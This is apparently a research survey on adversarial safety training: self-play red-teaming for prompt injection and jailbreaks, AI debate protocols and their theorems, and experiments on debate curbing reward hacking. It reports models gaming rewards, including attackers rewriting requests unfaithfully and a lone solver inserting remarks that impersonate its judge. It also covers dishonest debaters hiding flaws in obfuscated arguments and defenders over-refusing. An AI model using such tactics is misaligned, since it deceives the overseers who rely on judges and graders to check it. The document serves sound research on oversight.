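where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of using the tactic, $r$ is the tactic's average reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model uses both tactics equally and a success earns 1, the attacker uses the better one 2.7 times as often at AdvGame's weight of 0.1. At Self-RedTeam's weight of 0.01, it uses the better one about 22,000 times as often.

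Liu and colleagues measured the collapse by training an attacker against a fixed defender and having GPT-4o classify its attacks using a list of 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. The attacker kept returning to disinformation campaigns even when the seed requests were about something else. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. The self-play attacks were also much less predictable under the base model, with a perplexity of 24.7 compared with 8.6. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of novelty, though incoherent writing would also raise perplexity.

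Self-play helps keep attacks varied because the defender gets plenty of practice against any common tactic. That tactic then succeeds less often, and eventually another earns more reward. This doesn't always work. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both the attacker and the defender, with separate weights, attack diversity still collapsed, and two recent techniques for preserving variety under GRPO did not fix it.

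OpenAI had the same trouble in early work on GPT-Red, an attacker that specialises in prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in self-play with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies. Training only the attacker made this collapse more likely, and the resulting attackers did worse against defenders they had not trained against.

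The fix was to train GPT-Red against many defenders, each strong against different attacks. Suppose half the defenders can be beaten only by one tactic and the other half only by another. An attacker that always uses the same tactic wins half the time, while one that first identifies the kind of defender it faces can win every time. GPT-Red can do this because it is allowed to query the defender before submitting its final attack.

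In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. Variety among opponents can therefore help even without co-training, though it would not help if a single tactic beat every defender. The other evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is mostly the researchers' own reading of them, with no count of tactics like the one for Self-RedTeam.

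### Breaking the rules of the scenario

Liu and colleagues' attacker also became less faithful when it trained against a fixed defender. The share of its rewrites that kept the seed's harmful or harmless intent fell to about 60%.

An attacker can gain reward by rewriting requests unfaithfully. AdvGame sets rewards by the category of the original request, so an attacker given a harmless request could ask for something harmful instead and earn reward when the defender deflects it. The defender would meanwhile learn to comply with harmful prompts. AdvGame prevents this with a judge that compares each prompt with the original request. An unfaithful prompt can never rank above a faithful one, and the defender does not train on it. Self-RedTeam only penalizes the attacker, so unfaithful rewriting still benefits the attacker if it earns more reward than the penalty removes.

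In the Microsoft game, attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the defender, especially in longer conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the prompt score to zero when the attacker's text is formatted like an answer, with features such as code blocks or numbered lists.

GPT-Red's scenarios specify what the attacker may change, typically one tool response or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models check each attack, and an invalid one earns 0. In scenarios about forbidden content, Wallace and colleagues also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. They reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content too, because the defender's reply would add nothing materially new.

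A reward of 0 removes the gain from cheating. But if an honest failure also earns 0, cheating is no worse than failing, so the attacker has a reason to follow the rules only if some valid attacks succeed. The checks also can't catch everything. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous instructions, where the grader recorded a violation even though the defender had done nothing clearly wrong.

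### Paying the defender to finish its task

GPT-Red's defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. An agent that stops work whenever it reads something suspicious resists the attack but fails the task. Rewarding task completion therefore discourages needless refusal, as harmless prompts do in other red-team games. Every attack in GPT-Red's injection scenarios interrupts legitimate work, so a defender that refuses to continue always loses the reward for completing it.

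The arrangement also discourages gibberish. If an attack merely confuses the agent, the defender loses its reward, but the attacker gets no reward unless the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This does not apply to all of GPT-Red's training, because when a user message tries to override higher-priority instructions, the rewards are often symmetrical and any violation of those instructions can count as a win.

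OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and its normal capabilities were unaffected in tests of general capability and over-refusal. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives an over-refusal rate, so the over-refusal result can't be compared with those for Self-RedTeam or AdvGame.

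The task reward is a good reason to expect little over-refusal in agent work, but a weaker one for requests about dangerous topics. On those requests, the defender's reward in the game depends on how harmful its answer is, so it would do well by refusing everything. Only the rest of the model's training would discourage that.

### Which parts of AdvGame mattered

In AdvGame's main version, a judge picks the better of two responses, and both players learn from the winners and losers. This version generates the training text with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Paulus and colleagues changed these features one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show how often attacks from two benchmarks succeeded, and the third scores general helpfulness.

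| Version | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 55.5 |
| Main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 51.5 |

Training the attacker halved the success of WildJailbreak attacks but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The judge and the averaging mattered more, so most of AdvGame's improvement seems to come from better feedback and steadier training, and less from an improving attacker.

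None of these tests isolates the effect of the swapped reward or the separate weights. The nearest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and the GRPO version of AdvGame, which differ in both respects. On Qwen, the GRPO version cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 41.1% to 22.3%, but raised that of HarmBench's plain harmful requests from 3.8% to 8.4%. On Llama, it was much harder to attack, but it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 72.8% for Self-RedTeam.

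Even that 72.8% may understate Self-RedTeam's performance, because it comes from a Llama model that Paulus and colleagues retrained. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their own Llama model. The two teams used different judges, but their figures for Qwen, where Paulus and colleagues tested the original trained model, are within a percentage point.

The main version of AdvGame also made Llama refuse more. Its compliance on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write the full range of harmless prompts that look like attacks, so the defender got too little practice answering them. If so, a weak attacker can cause over-refusal even when the defender's reward discourages it. The obvious remedy is to add such prompts to the training data, but Paulus and colleagues didn't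 do this because they wanted to keep the focus on the game.

### Whether the game should be zero-sum

The main theoretical reason to use a zero-sum game is Liu and colleagues' safety theorem. Its proof relies on the attacker having an incentive to expose every unsafe response. An attacker with a different objective might leave some of them unexposed.

AdvGame's attacker still has this incentive where it matters most, because it earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request. The swap removes only the incentive to expose responses that are bad in other ways, such as gibberish. Wen and colleagues' version of the guarantee covers only the defender's replies, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's reward.

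Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't quite describe their own training either. If their extra rewards count as limits on strategy, the theorem guarantees safety only against permitted attackers. Its proof also uses a hypothetical attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt. That would break the rule that attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts.

Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has a unique Nash equilibrium, because the KL penalty leaves each player with a single best strategy. The penalty also ensures that any prompt the reference attacker might write has some chance of appearing, so the defender can't neglect any of them. But their ideal defender can use the original request and its category, while the trained defender sees only the attacker's rewrite. The result therefore assumes away the hardest part of the defender's job, recognising a disguised request.

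Neither theorem is a strong reason to choose one reward over the other. When the judge scores the quality of the response, AdvGame's argument about gibberish is sound and the swap is an easy precaution. The swap matters less when the judge scores only harm. Running AdvGame with a sign-reversed reward and counting the unreadable responses would show how much the swap contributes.

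## Arguments that neither debater can check

Debate relies on each debater to do the checking that the judge can't. Because the game is zero-sum, a debater always gains by exposing the other's false statement. This incentive helps the judge only if the debater can find the mistake.

### What optimal debate could settle

Irving and colleagues prove that debate could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE. For each such problem, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer after polynomially many statements if both debaters play optimally. Without debaters, such a judge could answer only problems in P, the class solvable in polynomial time.

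Their example is counting primes. As a small case, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also say how many are in the lower half, and she correctly says four. That leaves three for the numbers from 9 to 16, where the only primes are 11 and 13, so Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to the second group, then to 15 and 16, and finally to 15. The judge only has to check whether 15 is prime.

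Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits takes about 1,000 rounds. Alice's best strategy is to give the right count at the start, because Bob then has no half with a wrong count to point to.

But Bob has to know which half is false. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to $n$ binary digits takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, or $2^{500}$ here, which is more than any computer could carry out. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

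### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to stop several kinds of evasion. For example, a debater could question a saved copy of its opponent, or the opponent's teammate in the human trials, to stop the opponent from changing what a statement meant. But a dishonest debater could still often build an "obfuscated argument", which contained a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

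Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number. A fast test shows that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, but doesn't find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could keep halving the range and find a factor in roughly a thousand steps, and there is no known fast way to factor a number this large.

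Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would really defeat debate. The honest side can offer a proof that the test works, which looks quite different from a list of ranges. But they also give a recipe for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and neither debater knows which.

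The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion in the same way. To defend A, it picks another uncertain statement B and asserts both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. Doing this for both original assertions gives four new ones, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 levels there are about a million assertions, only one of which is false.

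Suppose half the long arguments that a judge sees are honest and half contain one flaw among a million steps. The judge can check 100 steps, and neither debater can say where to look. An honest argument always passes, and a flawed one passes 99.99% of the time. A judge who accepts only the arguments that pass is right 50.005% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

No debater can do better by changing strategy. An honest debater who can't find the flaw can only say that there must be one, and a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. If the judge instead rejects all such arguments, honest debaters lose too, and the verdict still doesn't depend on the truth. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the flaw and win, so this equilibrium exists only because real debaters have limited computing power.

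This happens only if a few false steps are enough to ruin the argument, there are too many steps to search, and neither debater knows where the false ones are. There must also be honest arguments that are just as long and fragile, or the judge could reject all such arguments. The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that someone would have found a flaw if there were one.

The last condition fails for RSA-2048, because the judge can understand why factoring is hard. It seems more likely to hold in physics. An expert may sense from long practice that an argument takes an awkward route, but that feeling is hard to justify step by step to someone without the same experience.

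Honest arguments in the physics debates were often fragile too. Two of them had 20 to 30 steps when only partly written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side. An argument that needs 30 independent steps, each 99% certain, is only 74% certain overall. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the planted flaws, so their debates show that obfuscation is possible but not how often it would succeed.

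They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can establish only claims in MA. In practice, these are claims with an argument short enough for a debater to write out in full.

### When honesty is only one equilibrium

Obfuscation can defeat even a judge who never makes a mistake. A fallible judge creates another problem, which Abram Demski examined in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In his version of the game, the players take turns replying to each other. If the judge thinks a reply refutes the previous statement, the player who replied earns 1 point and the player who made the statement loses 2. Conceding earns 0. Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has an honest refutation that the judge would accept.

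Honest play is then an equilibrium. A player who gives a false refutation gains 1 but loses 2 when the other player refutes it, so conceding is better. If the penalty were only 1, it would cancel the gain, and a false refutation would earn points on average because the debate might end before the other player replies.

But false refutations may also be available against every honest argument. Suppose the first player always has a convincing reply and always uses it. If the second player objects to the opening statement, it gains 1 and then loses 2, so it concedes at once. The first player can therefore open with any statement, true or false, and the judge learns nothing. This equilibrium is also subgame-perfect. The first player's threat to reply is credible because replying earns it a point and the second player then concedes.

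Demski had argued that these payoffs were better than zero-sum ones, which give a losing player an incentive to keep arguing in the hope of getting the last word. Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments. If every line of argument soon reaches a true statement that has no convincing answer, the honest player gets the last word, and honesty is the only equilibrium even in a zero-sum debate. But if every statement has a convincing answer, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty.

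Demski accepted this and added a correction to the post, conceding that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. He still preferred to make a weaker assumption than Shah's. He assumed that convincing false replies always exist but are harder to find than true ones, so training might reach the honest equilibrium even though the rules allow others. But under this assumption, sufficiently capable debaters would have no reason to be honest, since they could find the false replies too.

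### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to stop the debaters from leaving out steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), one debater writes out all its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other debater points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. An honest debater can find a false step by predicting how a person would judge each one.

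If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large $T$ is, so a person would read only a small, fixed number of sentences from a long legal contract.

The result covers problems in which a model follows instructions for a polynomial number of steps, some of which need human judgement. It also covers problems in which the model proposes a solution, such as a plan, and defends it in a polynomial number of such steps. These correspond to versions of P, NP and MA in which the computation can consult a person.

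Competition between the debaters is essential here. A single prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE when the problem has an exact mathematical definition, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem fails when the computation has to consult human judgement as a black box.

This protocol defeats the RSA-2048 trick because a debater who claims to have ruled out every factor would have to write out more than $10^{300}$ divisions. But the honest debater must also write out its whole argument, which may exclude the very answers that splitting arguments was supposed to make checkable. A model may reach a correct answer quickly through patterns it has learned, while an argument that a person could follow might be far too long to write.

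### Prover-estimator debate

An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument can still say how likely each part is to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. Such code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

Barnes and Christiano had already allowed debaters to state probabilities. They saw that the judge could not simply pick the better-looking answer each time, because if a claim is 98% likely and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks better 98% of the time. They therefore used a scoring rule that gives the accurate estimate the higher score on average.

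In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues make estimating probabilities the opponent's only task. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into parts. A fixed rule determines what the parts imply about the whole.
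4. The estimator gives each part a probability.
5. The prover picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After the last split, the prover says whether the remaining claim's probability is too low, too high or about right, and a person then judges that claim directly.

The prover earns reward for correctly predicting whether the estimator's next figures, or the person's judgement, will come out above or below the estimator's earlier figure. Let $p$ be the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and $p'$ the probability implied by its new figures for the parts. Let $s$ be 1 if the prover called $p$ too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. If there are $d$ rounds of splitting and $r$ is a fraction below 1, the prover's average rewards are:

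| Stage | Prover's reward |
|---|---|
| Opening | $r^{d+1}$ × the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer |
| Splitting, with $k$ counting down from $d$ to 1 | $r^{k}\,s\,(p'-p)$ |
| Human judgement | $s\,(\text{verdict}-p)$, where the verdict is 1 or 0 |

The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. The stakes rise at every stage, so a late correction can outweigh everything the prover lost earlier.

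For example, say there is one round of splitting and $r$ is ½. The claim that a drug works rests on ten trials and holds unless at least five of them are wrong. A mathematical claim rests on a ten-step proof, and every step must be right. In each case below, the prover asserts that the claim is true.

| Case | Estimator's figure for the claim | Its figure for each part | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
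| Either claim, true, and the estimator agrees | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Drug claim, true, but the estimator denies it | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Proof, correct, but the estimator denies it | 0% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Proof with one flaw that nobody can locate | 0% | 90% | 0 |

When both claims are true and the estimator agrees, the prover earns only the opening reward of ½ × ½. If the estimator denies the drug claim, it has to keep its later figures consistent with 0% by supposing that at least five of the ten trials are wrong, so it gives each trial a 50% probability of being sound. The prover picks any trial and says that 50% is too low. The person finds the trial sound, and the prover earns 0.5. If the estimator instead admits that all ten trials are sound, it contradicts its opening figure and loses the same 0.5. Either way, the estimator would have done better to agree at the start.

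The estimator loses much less by denying the correct proof. It only has to give each of the ten steps a 90% probability of being correct, as if one of them were wrong. When the person finds the chosen step correct, the prover earns only 0.1.

The estimator gives the same figures for the flawed proof, and there they are accurate. If the prover picks a step and claims that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it averages zero. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw, but the same reply works against an honest proof of the same form.

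### What the theorems guarantee

Whether an honest prover can win depends on how sensitive the claim is to errors in its parts. A split is ρ-stable if, for any $e$, errors of at most $e$ in the estimator's probability for each part lead to an error of at most $\rho e$ in its implied probability for the whole. The ten trials have a ρ of 2, because errors of 50% on each trial are enough to overturn the claim completely. The ten-step proof has a ρ of 10. The protocol sets $r$ to $1/\rho$.

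The completeness theorem assumes that every split is ρ-stable and that the prover can answer every part correctly. An honest prover then earns, on average, at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any estimator, however powerful. The soundness theorem drops both assumptions. For any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that holds its average reward below

$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

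where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. Lying therefore costs the prover reward even when its argument is obfuscated. If stability and the prover's ability to answer each fail on at most 1% of questions, these bounds imply that a prover close to equilibrium answers more than 95% of questions correctly. The guarantee is an average over questions and says nothing about any particular one.

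In this equilibrium, the prover commits first and the estimator replies. This order was a mistake in prover-verifier games because the prover chose to reveal nothing. In debate, the payoff rule and the person's judgement are in place before either debater moves, and a prover that says nothing useful earns less than an honest one.

The soundness proof constructs the estimator by starting with equal probabilities and repeatedly correcting any error the prover could exploit. The number of corrections is limited, so the estimator is not much larger than the prover when each claim has only a few parts. But the bound on its size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for claims split into $q$ parts, which is about a billion when $q = 10$. Each correction also uses the true answers, which nobody has. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not whether training would find it.

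The estimator must also have access to whatever information the prover has. Suppose the prover in the last row of the table can identify the flawed step but the estimator can't. The prover can pick that step, claim that 90% is too high, and earn 0.9 when the person agrees. It would earn more by defending a false claim and exposing its own mistake than by being honest. When a commenter asked about a flaw that only the prover can see, Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to be the same model or similar ones. He suggested letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a stronger model than the estimator, the guarantee no longer holds.

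### The price of an unstable argument

The stability condition in the 2025 version of the protocol limited the error in each part's probability given the answers to earlier parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected a mistake in that version's main theorem in a July 2026 revision. The new condition limits only the error in each part's overall probability, so it also covers errors that occur together. Suppose an estimator claims a 10% chance that all ten trials are wrong for the same reason. Each trial's overall probability is then off by only 10%, but the estimate implies that if one trial is wrong, all the others are too.

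In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the first version of the condition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The revised condition admits such arguments, but the reward for honesty can become tiny. The table compares three ways of splitting a claim until it depends on about a million small ones.

| Each split | ρ | Rounds | Honest prover's guaranteed reward |
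|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parts, claim fails if five are wrong | 2 | 6 | 1/128 |
| Two parts, both needed | 2 | 20 | about 1/2,000,000 |
| Ten parts, all needed | 10 | 6 | 1/10,000,000 |

A reward of one in two million is useful only if the estimator's margin $\eta$ is even smaller, and the bound on the estimator's size grows with $1/\eta^2$. For a proof that needs every step, writing out all million steps, as in doubly-efficient debate, would take less work. If the protocol keeps $r$ at a value suited to stable arguments, the estimator does better by calling the correct proof false, as in the ten-step example, so the protocol in effect rejects true claims whose only arguments are fragile.

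Brown-Cohen and Irving stress that this reduces usefulness but not safety, since soundness doesn't depend on stability. They are right, but obfuscated arguments were a problem largely because they looked like honest ones. Barnes said she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because anyone can be safe from it by ignoring every argument that might contain it. In her view, the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. This seems fair for the long conjunctive arguments, which the protocol still can't accept efficiently or distinguish from obfuscated ones.

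Very stable arguments, however, may not need the protocol. In the first row of the table, a false conclusion requires at least 15,625 of the million small claims to be false, so a judge who checks one claim at random has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false one. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that random checks are enough for arguments this stable. Prover-estimator debate helps most when the judge can't tell in advance whether an argument is stable, because a dishonest prover gains nothing on average by presenting a fragile one.

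It is an open question how many important claims have stable arguments. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find. She mentions translation learned without paired texts, where a model may know what a sentence means without having a compact argument for it. She also acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau suggested a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, when they can see the proof but the judge can't. He said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

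### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 version of the paper included a way to make fragile arguments stable. Wherever an argument needs one human judgement, the prover supplies many pieces of evidence for that judgement, and the majority decides. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 pieces is wrong less than once in $10^{20}$ cases.

But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't check whether the pieces of evidence are independent. This affects safety as well as usefulness, because the debaters are arguing about what most of the evidence supports. If the pieces share a fault, most of them can be wrong, and the prover is then rewarded for giving the answer they support instead of the true one.

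A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out how bad this could be. Suppose ten drug trials all rely on the same laboratory, whose measurements are unusable 10% of the time. Each trial is wrong only 10% of the time, so checking the error rate of one kind of trial reveals nothing unusual. But the trials all fail together, so the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and adding more trials doesn't help.

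A fault that spoils only some of the trials can do more damage than the shared fault that the post describes as the worst case. If a fault spoils a random 51 of 101 trials each time it occurs, it can occur almost 20% of the time while each trial is wrong only 10% of the time. The majority is wrong whenever the fault occurs, so it is wrong almost 20% of the time.

Weak correlation can also matter. If each piece is wrong with probability $e$ and the errors of any two pieces have correlation $c$, the post's bound on the chance that a very large majority is wrong works out as

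$$\frac{c\,e(1-e)}{c\,e(1-e)+\left(\tfrac12-e\right)^2}.$$

With $e$ at 10% and $c$ at 0.01, the bound is about 0.56%, and some patterns of error come arbitrarily close to it. By the post's calculation, no amount of evidence at this correlation is worth more than 100 independent pieces. That comparison overstates the value of correlated evidence, because it is based on the spread of the votes and not the chance of a wrong majority. A hundred independent pieces would give a wrong majority far less than 0.56% of the time.

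The July 2026 revision leaves out the majority-vote construction. The revision's stability condition already allows for errors that occur together, so the post's argument doesn't affect the new theorems. The post's argument still applies to anyone who uses a majority vote to turn a fragile argument into a stable one, because the theorems only ensure that the prover reports what its evidence implies under the agreed rule.

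As a partial defense, the post proposes that an auditor estimate the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and refuse to rely on a majority when the bound is too high. This requires past debates in which the auditor eventually learned the truth, and a prover could behave well only until it had built up a good record. The debaters could also argue about whether the evidence is independent, but evidence for independence may share a fault too.

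## Critics that win by swaying the judge

A debater can win without a good argument if it has learned what sways the judge. In the simplest debate game, a solver answers a question and a critic argues that the answer is wrong. The solver earns 1 if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns 1 if the judge rejects it. If one side learns to win whether or not the answer is correct, the verdict no longer depends on the answer and the game becomes degenerate.

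What the solver can learn depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. The rates below are illustrative.

| State of the game | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's extra reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic mostly finds real errors | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Critic usually wins | 15% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 |
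| Solver always wins | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Suppose the judge rejects any answer that draws a long, emphatic critique. The critic writes one every time and earns 1, the most it can get. The solver earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong, so it can't gain by changing its strategy either. This is an equilibrium, and unlike an obfuscated argument, it works even when both players know the right answer. The problem is the reward, because a critic that reported only real errors would earn more by writing long, emphatic critiques of every answer.

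In the second row, the critic wins about nine debates in ten, but the solver still earns more for right answers and can keep improving. A high win rate for the critic is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove the game has become useless.

### A trained critic and a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this game at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

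One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about two thirds of them alone, slightly more than the solver at the start, but the solver soon overtook it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. They sampled the judge's vote eight times per debate. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

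The solver's peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% when it faced the judge without a critic, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when it was rewarded for matching the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and training on the true answers.

After accuracy peaked, the solver trained without a critic kept gaining reward while its accuracy fell, whereas with debate accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference is the more important one because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't simply stop training there.

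Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict matches the truth and 0 when verdicts and truth are unrelated. For a judge that does better than chance, it equals

$$\sqrt{(a-b)(u-v)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $u$ and $v$ are the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are right. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.52. If it accepts 68 right answers and 28 wrong ones, its accuracy is 70%, the same as if it accepted everything, and its correlation is only 0.09.

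The correlation fell steadily when the solver faced the judge alone, but lasted much longer under debate. The lone solver had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. None of this behavior appeared in the debate runs, though the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

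Part of the contrast may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep it stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver's answers. A lone solver trained that slowly would probably also take longer to start cheating. A baseline at the lower rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, but the peak is only two points higher. The 99.87% probability that debate is better was calculated as if repeated attempts at the same problem were independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident.

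### What the word limit bought

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every prompt, because the judge favored long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that accuracy collapsed. A judge that rejected everything would stop the solver from learning but would not make it less accurate. The collapse may have happened because the judge's remaining preferences had little to do with correctness, or because training the critic damaged the solver, which shares its weights.

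The remedy was to limit each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words the critic started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

The limit removes one way of swaying the judge but not the incentive to do so. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its critiques identified steps the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number should be real or complex.

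The restriction can also keep a critic from fully explaining a valid objection. A critic can name a wrong step in a competition problem in 150 words, but a subtle error in a long piece of research or a large program may need more explanation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and expect judge hacking to be the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

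Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that dishonest critiques can be acceptable, because developers would deploy the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. The test is also demanding for the solver, which has to prepare for any attack, while the critic has the advantage of seeing the solution before choosing one.

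The argument holds as long as right answers survive the attack more often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tested this indirectly by telling the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The solver learned to ignore its instructions and reached roughly the usual peak accuracy. With a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, but the solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a normally prompted critic.

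The critic's dishonesty does not seem to come from ignorance. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used the true answers to train the critic. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest the judge's verdicts may be too noisy or too hard to change.

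The judging rule probably makes this harder, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even after a critic exposes a real mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Irving and colleagues' original debate scheme was meant to save the judge that work.

Several simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. Debates that allowed draws or used a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic.

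Kenton and colleagues found a likely reason why players learn to sway the judge so easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, rewards from true answers generalised much worse to new problems, while rewards from the judge were affected less. Players may be able to exploit the same weakness in the judge on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill has to cover many different ones.

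### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

A rebuttal gives the solver a chance to answer the critic, but adding one brought no improvement with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by disabling its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

The lone solver now hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this down, and adding a rebuttal after the critic slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. The weak judge's correlation started lower but declined at a similar rate, so Kenton and colleagues suspect that the rate of decline matters more than the starting level. This fits the table of acceptance rates, since a small but lasting advantage for right answers gives the solver something to learn from throughout training.

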